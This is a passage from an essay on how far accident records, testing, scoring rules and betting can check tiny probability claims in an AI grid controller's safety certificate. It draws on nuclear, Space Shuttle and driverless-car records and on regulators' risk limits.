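*Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) explains that the principle applies only if the event is fixed beforehand and the trial is run once, because with enough events or trials, something improbable becomes likely. Any blackout is very improbable if one describes it in enough detail afterwards, and somebody wins the lottery every week. A safety specification fixes the event, but a single trial is harder to arrange. If a regulator certifies a thousand grids for thirty years, and each is exactly at the limit, the probability of at least one harm event is about 3%. With a million grids, it is 63% in a single year. An investigator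 who looked only at the grid where the accident happened would wrongly conclude that its certificate had been refuted.

The regulator can treat the whole fleet as one trial and decide in advance how many harm events would count as a refutation. For the thousand grids over thirty years, two or more harm events would have a probability of about 1 in 2,300 if the claim were true.

Some mathematicians preferred a weaker principle, that improbable events happen rarely in repeated trials. This principle is safer, but we can't use it to test a claim about a single deployment. According to Shafer and Vovk, Andrei Kolmogorov thought we could assume that the usual outcome had occurred in a particular case only if we had reason to think the case had no special features. A new kind of AI controller may well have special features.

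There is no agreed threshold below which a probability counts as zero. *On Falsifiable Statistical Hypotheses* (2022) instead examines which hypotheses are falsifiable. Roughly, a hypothesis is falsifiable if, for any error rate we choose, some test wrongly rejects it no more often than that and is almost certain to reject it given enough trials if it is false. "The harm rate is at most one in a million" is falsifiable in this sense. But the test may need any number of trials, and a system deployed once provides only one.

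### How much a year or an accident should change our minds

Comparing likelihoods avoids the need for a fixed threshold. Suppose the certificate's defenders put the yearly probability of harm at 10⁻⁶ and a critic puts it at 10⁻³. A harm-free year favours the defenders by a factor of about 1.001 (0.999999/0.999), while a year with harm favours the critic by a factor of 1,000. It would take about 6,900 harm-free years to offset one year with harm.

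| Critic's yearly probability | Factor by which a harm-free year favours 10⁻⁶ | Factor by which an accident favours the critic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 1.000001 | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.001 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.11 | 100,000 |

An accident is therefore strong evidence against the claim only if a much higher probability of harm was plausible beforehand. Engineers who started with 99.9% credence in 10⁻⁶ and 0.1% in 10⁻³ would give the two figures almost equal credence after one accident. If they had started with odds of a million to one in favour of 10⁻⁶, they would still favour it by 1,000 to 1.

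A developer can correctly derive "below one in a million, given this model and these data" from a bad model, so an accident does not show that anyone made a mistake in the calculation. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines safety relative to the posterior, so an accident could count against the posterior but would not refute the paper's theorem.

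Operating experience alone can hardly show that the certificate is correct. By the rule of three, 95% confidence requires about three million system-years without harm, or three thousand years on a thousand grids. Many fleets that meet the certified limit would also fail this test. A fleet with a harm rate just under the limit would pass only 5% of the time, and a fleet ten times safer would pass 74% of the time.

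A badly wrong certificate takes much less time to refute. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000 per grid per year, a fleet of a thousand grids will have its first harm event after about a year on average. But that event is the kind of harm the certificate was meant to rule out.

### The limits of testing

Aviation's best-known requirement for critical systems is a probability of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight-hour. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes this figure as a target for the safety argument, not a measurement. The paper adds that AI alignment has no comparable number to calculate with, because it lacks base rates, stable systems and a manageable list of ways to fail.

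Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing. For someone with no prior beliefs about it, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The program therefore has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. To have an even chance of another billion hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

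Fixing faults during testing improves reliability less and less, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In one military-style command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

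In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, testers would wait 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Other evidence can add to testing, but Littlewood and Strigini thought it would fall well short of supporting a claim of tiny probability. Suppose we knew nothing about a development method beforehand, and all n systems it has produced were ultra-reliable. The probability that the next system will be ultra-reliable too is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so even after ten successes there is a 1 in 12 chance that it won't be.

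Computers can run tests much faster than real time, as Butler and Finelli acknowledged. Testing a system that receives one input a day to their standard would take about 16 months if each test took a tenth of a second, though they warned that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it. The grid controller acts once an hour, so it would make about 26 billion decisions in three million years. At a tenth of a second per decision, a thousand computers could simulate them in a month.

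In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the procedure for deciding whether each output was right. The grid's simulator would probably be the world model itself, so a month of tests would show only how the controller copes with storms the engineers had thought of. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone could demonstrate, because they thought the limit depended on the system and the available evidence.

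Another reply is to claim less at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues that a new type of aircraft needs only enough confidence for its first six months with a small fleet. If nothing fails, that experience supports confidence in the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

This is a good way to limit exposure, but it can't justify confidence by itself. By the formula above, the probability of getting through every stage without a failure is the initial experience divided by the final total, however many stages there are. Someone with no prior beliefs would still assign a probability of one half to a failure before the total doubled. The 2014 argument avoids this because it also relies on evidence that the software has no faults. If engineers are 90% confident of that, their probability that the system runs without a software failure never falls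 below 90%, however long it runs.

Evidence from a different environment can also raise confidence only up to a limit. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an autonomous vehicle has handled 200 scenarios in a new environment without failure. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from its old environment raises confidence from 0.844 to about 0.899, where it levels off. Prior assumptions, including how closely the old environment resembles the new one, set that limit.

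### Checking the model on commoner events

The grid's world model also gives probabilities for events that happen every month, and engineers can check whether those probabilities are calibrated. For example, about 1% of the events given a probability of 1% should happen. Suppose the model predicts an average of 12 independent line faults a year. Under the model, a year with at least 30 faults has a probability of about 1 in 110,000. If engineers had planned this check in advance and then saw such a year, they would have good reason to reject the model, even if nobody had been hurt.

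As with the two versions of the storm theory that agree about disturbances, passing this check would not show that the model is right about injuries. Near misses are more informative because they test later steps on the way to harm. Suppose the engineers reach one in a million as follows:

- a serious disturbance occurs in 1 year out of 10
- the controller mishandles 1 disturbance in 100
- the backup then fails 1 time in 100
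- 1 in 10 of the resulting blackouts injures somebody.

If the backup failed two of the first five times it was needed, the engineers could reject their figure, because under that figure the chance of two failures in five is 1 in 1,000. Probably nobody would have been injured.

Subset simulation uses the same idea to estimate a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts it to failures such as jailbreaks of language models, where experts can't specify the intermediate events by hand. In a simulation, engineers can start many runs from the point where the controller has just failed, but on real grids they have to wait for the controller to fail. To confirm the backup's figure of 1 in 100, they would need about 300 controller failures, which would take 300,000 grid-years. That is a tenth of three million, but still far too long. Engineers could collect failures faster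 by causing them deliberately, but those failures might not resemble real ones.

The checks also depend on what the operators recorded. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or intervened needlessly. Salako and Muhammad find that even people who try to use such data conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

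It can be hard to tell which kind of failure occurred. If the monitor makes the car brake, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it with a model. The grid's safety specification creates the same difficulty because it uses a comparison with doing nothing. After a harmful blackout, the developer could argue that doing nothing would have been just as bad, and would probably use the world model to support this.

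### Scoring forecasts

A scoring rule penalises a forecaster based on the stated probability and the outcome. It is strictly proper if forecasters can minimise their expected penalty only by stating their real credence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

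| Forecast | Brier, no harm | Brier, harm | Logarithmic, no harm | Logarithmic, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 10⁻¹² | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

Suppose the true annual probability of harm is 1 in 1,000. There is still a 90% chance that a century will pass without harm, and if it does, a forecaster who said one in a million will score better than one who said 1 in 1,000 under both the Brier and logarithmic rules. If harm does occur, their Brier penalties for that year differ by only 0.2%, although one forecast was too low by a factor of a thousand. The logarithmic score separates the two forecasts much better. But when harm occurs, it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said zero, and with so few harm events, one mistaken entry in the accident log could decide the comparison.

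Ranges of probability are harder still to score. If a rule doesn't penalise wide ranges, forecasters can protect themselves by always answering "between 0 and 1", but if it does, unsure forecasters have a reason to report narrower ranges than they believe. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2012), Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no real-valued scoring rule is strictly proper for such forecasts. They avoided this problem by using a series of scores, each of which only breaks ties in the ones before it. This requires the forecaster to choose between reports by Γ-maximin, or by E-admissibility followed by Γ-maximin. An assessor would therefore need to know how a developer makes decisions before using the scores to judge whether the developer was being honest.

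### Betting against the certificate

In *ERCIM News*, Shafer describes another way to test forecasters, by treating their probabilities as offers to bet. A sceptic starts with an imaginary £1, decides each bet before seeing the outcome, and never adds more money. The betting score, or e-value, is the factor by which the money has grown, and a large score discredits the forecaster.

Suppose the sceptic starts with £1 and each year bets about a thousandth of the money on harm, at the certificate's odds of a million to one. A harm-free year then reduces the money by about a thousandth, and an accident multiplies it by about 1,000. If the first accident comes in the tenth year, the sceptic will have £991. If the certificate were correct, the probability of ever having that much would be at most 1 in 991, by Ville's inequality.

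These factors are the same likelihood ratios as before, so betting gets no more information from the record. Its advantage is that the sceptic must commit to a rival figure beforehand but can then continue for as long as the grid runs and stop at any time. The sceptic can also use winnings from bets on line faults to bet on harm.

The same test can be applied to a certificate for an upper probability. If the certified figure is one in a million, the developer in effect offers to sell bets on harm for a millionth of their payout, and no distribution in the credal set gives the buyer an expected profit. The developer doesn't offer to buy bets at that price, so the test can show that the figure is too low but not that it is too high.

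Shafer also restates Cournot's principle in terms of betting. If a forecaster has withstood a betting strategy in the past, we may predict that the forecaster will withstand a similar strategy in future. This limits what calibration can justify. If a model has withstood years of bets on line faults, we have reason to trust its probabilities for line faults, but a bet on fatal blackouts may not be similar enough to justify the same trust.

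Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose that regulators use real bets, in which a developer pays an entry fee for a licence whose value depends on later evidence. The licence would be designed so that only developers who comply expect to profit. They prove that a regulator can achieve this exactly when the distributions that break the rule form a credal set. A limit on one kind of harm meets this condition, but separate limits on two kinds generally don't, because a developer with two systems, each over a different limit, could choose between them at random and be under both limits on average.

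The incentives would also be weak for very rare harm. Suppose the fee is £100 million and the only evidence is whether harm occurs within a year. The most generous licence that gives no expected profit to a developer whose harm rate is at the limit pays £100,000,100 if no harm occurs and nothing if it does. Even a perfectly safe developer would gain only £100. A developer with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would lose about £100,000 on average, but the profits from running a grid could easily exceed that loss.

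### Catastrophes that leave no observers

All of these tests work only if someone survives to record the failure. In *Is a Doomsday Catastrophe Likely?* (2005), Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom warned against inferring from the Earth's long survival that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can find themselves only on planets that have survived, however rare those planets are.

Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If such catastrophes were common throughout the universe, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. From this and the estimated ages of other planets, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such natural catastrophes strike less often than about once every billion years.

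In *An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used humanity's survival to estimate an upper bound on the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, the probability of surviving that long would be only 10%. If it were 1 in 14,000, the probability would be below one in a million. They therefore consider a yearly risk above 1 in 14,000 almost impossible and one above 1 in 87,000 unlikely.

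Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that survivorship bias is unlikely to change their bounds on the risk of extinction from natural causes by much. The bias would be serious if people could begin to ask about extinction only after 200,000 years, because everyone who asked would have the same record of survival whatever the risk. If people could have asked much earlier, a high risk would mean that most of those asking lived near the start of their species' history, so a record as long as ours is evidence against a high risk. They point out that the record does not set a similar bound on dangers our ancestors never faced, such as nuclear war.

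Survival can be evidence even for people who could not have observed anything else. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who lives because fifty marksmen all miss, and who therefore has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. Likewise, someone who was alive before a dangerous experiment had no guarantee of surviving it, so they can arguably apply Bayes' rule to their survival in the usual way. But the update is tiny if they already thought the risk was small.

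### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, some people feared that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that, in the worst case, would convert all ordinary matter it touched into strange matter. Nobody could estimate the risk from past frequencies, because no such disaster had been recorded.

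Physicists looked for natural experiments instead. A review by Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Frank Wilczek relied mainly on theory but also noted that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic ray strikes. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz argued that if such collisions in space produced dangerous strangelets, some would drift into stars and make them explode. The number of stellar explosions astronomers see therefore puts an upper limit on the risk. This evidence largely avoids the selection effect, because people can survive the explosion of a distant star and observe it. Dar and colleagues put the probability of catastrophe below 2 in 100 million.

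The physicist Adrian Kent argued in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that bounds like this are not reassuring enough on their own, as some commentators had thought they were. With six billion people alive, a probability of 2 in 100 million allows for an expected 120 deaths, and the most conservative bound from Busza and colleagues allows for 60,000. Kent calculated that, to be consistent with ordinary policy on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, even ignoring future generations.

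Running the collider could not have settled whether the risk met Kent's standard. A run without catastrophe favours a risk of 10⁻¹⁵ over one of 2 in 100 million by a factor of only 1.00000002, and a catastrophe would have left nobody to do the calculation. The case for safety had to rest on answers to questions in physics, such as whether strangelets are stable and whether they have a positive charge, which would make them repel atomic nuclei. The comparison with the Moon also needed an assumption about speed, because a strangelet from a cosmic ray would hit the Moon fast enough that it might break up, while a collider could produce one almost at rest.

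Physicists can investigate many of these claims without risking the planet. Similarly, a developer who wants to certify that a one-off catastrophe is very unlikely could list the claims that the probability bound depends on and, for each claim, an observation that would make the developer withdraw the certificate.

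## How calculated accident probabilities have compared with accidents

Analysts calculated accident probabilities for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle before either had a long record, so we can now compare those probabilities with the accidents that followed. Driverless cars have a record with many more events. The intervals below are 95% confidence intervals and assume that accidents are independent and happen at a constant rate, which is only roughly true in any of these fields.

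### Nuclear reactors

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear plants. Such an assessment lists the sequences of failures that could cause an accident, estimates how often each would happen and adds up the frequencies. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years with the three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima) that occurred in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, which is about four times the estimated rate.

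Other sources count the accidents differently. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives a total of three to five events because cores melted in three reactors at Fukushima. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, cites a count of 11 by the analyst Cochran, who included early reactors such as the Sodium Reactor Experiment if they had ever supplied power to a grid.

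| Events counted | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate per reactor-year | 95% interval | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage at US light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | 1 in 150,000 to 1 in 690 | 17% |
| Three accidents worldwide | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 4% |
| The same, with three reactors at Fukushima | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9,200 to 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 900 |
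| Cochran's count | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 730 | 1 in 3 billion |

The first row is the fairest test because the study made its prediction for US commercial reactors, but a single accident is weak evidence. It is compatible with a rate seven times lower than the prediction or 29 times higher. The lower rows appear to fit the prediction much less well, but the last two count the Fukushima reactors as three independent failures, although one tsunami struck them all. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts, most of them in the industry's early years and many at experimental reactors. The World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by contrast, counts only Chernobyl and Fukushima as major accidents, in over 20,000 reactor-years.

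*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that statistical studies have almost universally found that these assessments dramatically underestimate the risk. Siu and colleagues reply that such studies assume exchangeability between plants that differ in design, site and operation, and that operators have made many improvements since the accidents. Recent calculations for individual US plants range from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. (The match with the 1975 figure is largely a coincidence, since the older study left out several kinds of accident.)

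The objection to pooling is fair, but anyone who excludes old accidents at other plants when judging a modern reactor must also exclude the thousands of years those plants ran without an accident. That leaves almost no record to compare with the reactor's calculated total.

The parts of the calculation are easier to check. Pumps and valves fail often enough to give good statistics, and Siu and colleagues report that these generally agree with the rates in the assessments. NRC researchers compared the assessments with statistics for five types of safety system and found reasonably good agreement for four, with too few data on the fifth. Early analysts overestimated how often events that could start an accident would happen, judging by later statistics.

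So if the totals were too low, the most likely reason is that they left out some causes of accidents. Benjamin and colleagues say that Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because of inadequate control-room instruments, which the 1975 study had not included, and that the human errors behind Chernobyl were beyond the scope of existing analyses. Of the three accidents, they regard only Fukushima as a known risk. Counting Fukushima alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's figure, and they take this as a sign that the figure was about right for the risks it covered.

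That seems generous, because Siu and colleagues note that the study gave no numerical estimate for external events, notably earthquakes, and Fukushima began with an earthquake and a tsunami. Arguably, none of the three accidents came from the risks included in the 1 in 20,000 estimate.

The newest calculated frequencies are too low to check against accident records. For new reactor designs, Siu and colleagues give core damage frequencies between 4 in 100 million and 2 in a million per reactor-year. Confirming even the highest of these with 95% confidence would require 1.5 million reactor-years without core damage. The world's reactors add about 450 reactor-years each year, according to Visualizing Energy, so this would take about 3,300 years.

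### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he found that estimates of the probability of losing a vehicle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

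A NASA official told the Los Angeles Times (*Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*) that the agency's estimate before Challenger had been 1 in 10,000. Benjamin and colleagues show two more analyses, one giving 1 in 35 and the other between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, a rate of 1 in 68, with an interval from 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

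| Estimated probability of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 1 in 120 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.4 | 39% |
| 1 in 35 | 3.9 | 90% |

The shuttle's flight record clearly refutes the managers' figure. The loss of Challenger on the 25th flight alone favours the engineers' figure over the managers' by a factor of nearly 800. However, the record doesn't show which of the more pessimistic estimates was best, because two losses in 135 flights favour 1 in 100 over 1 in 35 by a factor of only 1.5.

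NASA later built a much more detailed model. In *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, Hamlin, Canga and colleagues give a mean risk of 1 in 85 per mission, with a 90% range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59. They conclude that the model agrees closely with the flight history, which at the time was two losses in 129 flights, or about 1 in 65. This agreement is a weak test of the model, because the analysts built it after both accidents and included what they had learned from them. The model also describes the Shuttle of 2009, which was safer than the ones NASA lost.

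Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the later model to estimate the risk at earlier dates. The estimated risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, then fell mainly in steps after the accidents had shown engineers what to fix. Over the whole programme it fell almost tenfold. Benjamin and colleagues cite this work's figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight, while Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, repeats a slightly higher figure from a newspaper report.

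If the risk was 1 in 12 on each early flight, NASA had only a 12% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, as it did. Either NASA was fairly lucky or the retrospective figure is somewhat too high. The flights alone couldn't show which, because after 24 successes the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of loss was still 12% per flight. The record just before Challenger was therefore compatible with both the managers' estimate and one about ten thousand times higher.

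Benjamin and colleagues also removed the knowledge gained from the two accidents from the later model. They conclude that the real risk before the 25th flight was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time, and that it was still about three times higher before the 87th flight.

Uncrewed rockets show more clearly how risk changes, because they fail so often. Benjamin and colleagues cite 390 failures in 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999, which is 8.9%, with an interval from about 8% to 10%. For the rockets they examined, the probability of failure typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers removed the cause of each failure. Benjamin and colleagues fit the same curve to the Shuttle, but Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk fell in steps and sometimes rose. The Shuttle had only two losses, which are too few to show which description is right. Engineers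 working on a system that fails once in a million years have no such failures to learn from.

### Driverless cars

In 2016, researchers at RAND, a US research institute, used classical statistics to calculate that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no deadlier than human drivers. By the end of June 2026, cars run by the robotaxi company Waymo had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

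Waymo has therefore nearly reached RAND's mileage, but RAND's calculation applies only if nobody has died. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. It compares its crash rate with that of human drivers on similar roads, not with a rate it calculated in advance. The first three rows below are derived from its published differences and percentages, and the intervals treat the human rates as exact. The last row uses the US average of 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles.

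| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Any airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Death | 3 | not reported separately | unknown | unknown |

The evidence on injuries is strong. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

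The figure for serious injuries rests on only three crashes, so small problems with the records matter more. Waymo uses police reports to classify crashes as serious, and lists a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three of these unknown crashes were serious, the reduction would be 90%. The numbers are even smaller for single cities. Waymo reported no serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2, but a fleet of average human drivers would also have had none 30% of the time.

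It is also unclear how much we can learn about the software from the totals. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* looked at 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Waymo counts all of these crashes, which makes sense for judging whether its cars make the roads safer, but a specification limited to harm the controller caused would need a different count. The record also combines many software versions and, as Quartz (2026) notes, comes only from urban roads that the company had mapped beforehand.

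Zipper (2026) argues in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that the question is still open. That position is now hard to defend for injuries on the roads where Waymo operates. It is still reasonable for deaths, because even 271.3 million miles without a death would fall just short of 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is lower than human drivers'. The closest thing to a calculated figure comes from a simulation of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo says its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo's road record is too short to check these results.

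### Ranking weaknesses and forecasting totals

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) say critics misunderstand its purpose. Siu and colleagues write that "PRAs do not make predictions". They compare an assessment to a model of two dice, which makes seven the most likely total without implying that the next throw will be a seven. They add that, depending on the decision, the assessment's totals or the accident sequences behind them may be more useful. The sequences show which failures matter most. For example, the 1975 study showed that a small pipe break could contribute more to the risk than a large one, contrary to prevailing opinion. Hamlin and colleagues likewise describe the Shuttle model as a tool for finding strengths and weaknesses.

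This is a good reason to carry out such assessments. A comparison between two versions of the same plant can also be more reliable than either total, because many of the errors are the same in both and cancel out. But Siu and colleagues use the totals as forecasts too. They add up the calculated frequencies for all US plants and put the probability of core damage somewhere in the country at about 1 in 200 per year. A dice model that gave seven a probability of 1 in 6 would also be wrong if 500 of 1,000 throws came up seven. A certificate that compares a total with a limit depends on the accuracy of the total, even if the ranking is useful.

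The ranking of risks can be wrong for the same reason as the total. In the reconstruction by Benjamin and colleagues, most of the Shuttle's hidden risk came from the dangers that destroyed Challenger and Columbia. An assessment that underrated those dangers would have directed money to other risks. By 2006, after both accidents, NASA's model ranked debris striking the Shuttle during ascent as the largest single risk, at 1 in 250 per mission.

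Benjamin and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for risks that analysts have missed or underrated. In their cases, the true initial risk was usually three to ten times the known part, though the two were about equal for the Delta rocket, which reused proven technology. These factors come from systems with far higher calculated risks, so applying them to a certificate for one in a million would be a mistake. An overlooked cause adds a fixed amount to the probability of harm, however small the calculated probability is. If the grid's engineers have missed a cause with a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, the true probability is 1.2 times a calculated figure of 1 in 20,000, 11 times a figure of one in a million, and about 10,000 times a figure of one in a billion.

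## Stating small and imprecise probabilities to regulators and the public

A regulator who reads "harm below one in a million per year" will probably compare it with limits that other industries use. Some of those limits contain the same number and others look stricter, but they measure different things.

### Where existing limits come from

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), published by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into three bands. The lowest, "broadly acceptable", ends at an annual risk of death of 1 in a million for an individual. The highest begins at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them for society's benefit. HSE normally regards a risk in the highest band as unacceptable whatever the benefits. In the middle band, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE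 describes these figures as guidelines, not rigid benchmarks.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) based its limits on the annual risk of death from familiar activities, as it explained in 1992 guidance now published by the ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator. About 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE set the public's limit ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. One in a million was roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home, which doesn't lead people to change their behaviour. The one-in-a-million figure therefore came from a risk that people in Britain already ignored, not from a theory of how safe a new technology ought to be.

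An individual's risk also depends on which individual is considered. British nuclear inspectors consider a hypothetical person in the most exposed position. An average can hide the risk to such a person. If 100 people beside a substation each have a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and a million others have none, the average is about 1 in 100 million. HSE found that domestic gas killed 1 person in 1.51 million per year, averaged over Great Britain, which is within the broadly acceptable band. It still took action because landlords who skipped safety checks were putting their tenants at greater risk.

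The US safety goals for nuclear plants use the average person living nearby. According to the NRC, that person's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 1 person in 2,000 each year, the goal is at most 5 in 10 million per year. The NRC calls these figures goals, not limits. Its advisers also recommended a fundamental goal of 1 in 10,000 for core damage frequency, but the NRC declined to make preventing severe core damage a safety goal (NRC (2000) records the discussion). A reactor core can melt without killing anyone, so the risk of core damage is different from the risk of death.

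Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour looks much stricter. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *AC 25.1309-1B* traces it to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to the aircraft's systems, or one per 10 million flight-hours. They found it impractical to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions, such as the loss of all flight controls, and gave each an equal share of the total, which is one in a billion.

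The figure therefore applies to one failure condition, averaged over all the hours that all aircraft of a type are expected to fly. If a type flies 50 million hours, a single condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.05 times on average, and 100 such conditions would cause an average of five catastrophes. The FAA states that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that meeting the one-in-a-billion figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic.

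| Limit or goal | What it counts |
|---|---|
| HSE: 1 in a million per year | The death of one individual |
| HSE: 1 in 5,000 per year | An industrial accident that kills at least 50 people |
| NRC: 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | The prompt death of an average person near the plant |
| FAA: 1 in a billion per flight-hour | One catastrophic failure condition, averaged over a fleet |

The grid controller runs for 8,760 hours a year, so a limit of one in a billion per hour would allow 8.8 in a million per year, nearly nine times the grid's limit, and would cover only one of the ways the controller could fail. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues criticize how British industry uses HSE's figures. An AI developer who borrowed a number from another industry without its unit would make this misuse worse.

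### One person's death and everyone's

Suppose one hazard gives a particular person a one-in-a-million chance of dying this year, and another gives humanity a one-in-a-million chance of going extinct this year. That person's own risk is the same in both cases. But with 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths this year is about 8,200 from the second hazard and one millionth from the first.

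Expected deaths do not distinguish the extinction hazard from a more ordinary hazard that gives everyone an independent one-in-a-million risk of death each year. Both have an expected toll of about 8,200 deaths a year. The ordinary hazard's annual toll would rarely fall outside 8,000 to 8,400, and people could study the deaths and reduce them. The extinction hazard would almost certainly kill nobody in any given year, but if it did strike, nobody would be left to learn from it and future generations would never exist.

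HSE's separate limit for accidents with many deaths reflects a similar concern. HSE based it on the risk at Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial plants on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. HSE proposes that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. A common way to extend such a criterion is to keep the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths constant, which gives a limit of 1 in 820 billion per year for 8.2 billion deaths. HSE intended the criterion for major industrial sites and doubted that it was valid even for burst dams, so this extension is only an illustration, but it shows how lenient one in a million would be for extinction. Adrian Kent's figure of 10⁻¹⁵ for the collider was stricter than even the extended limit.

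The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that the physicist Arthur Compton would have stopped the first atomic bomb project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive during the project, so that limit allowed about 7,000 expected deaths.

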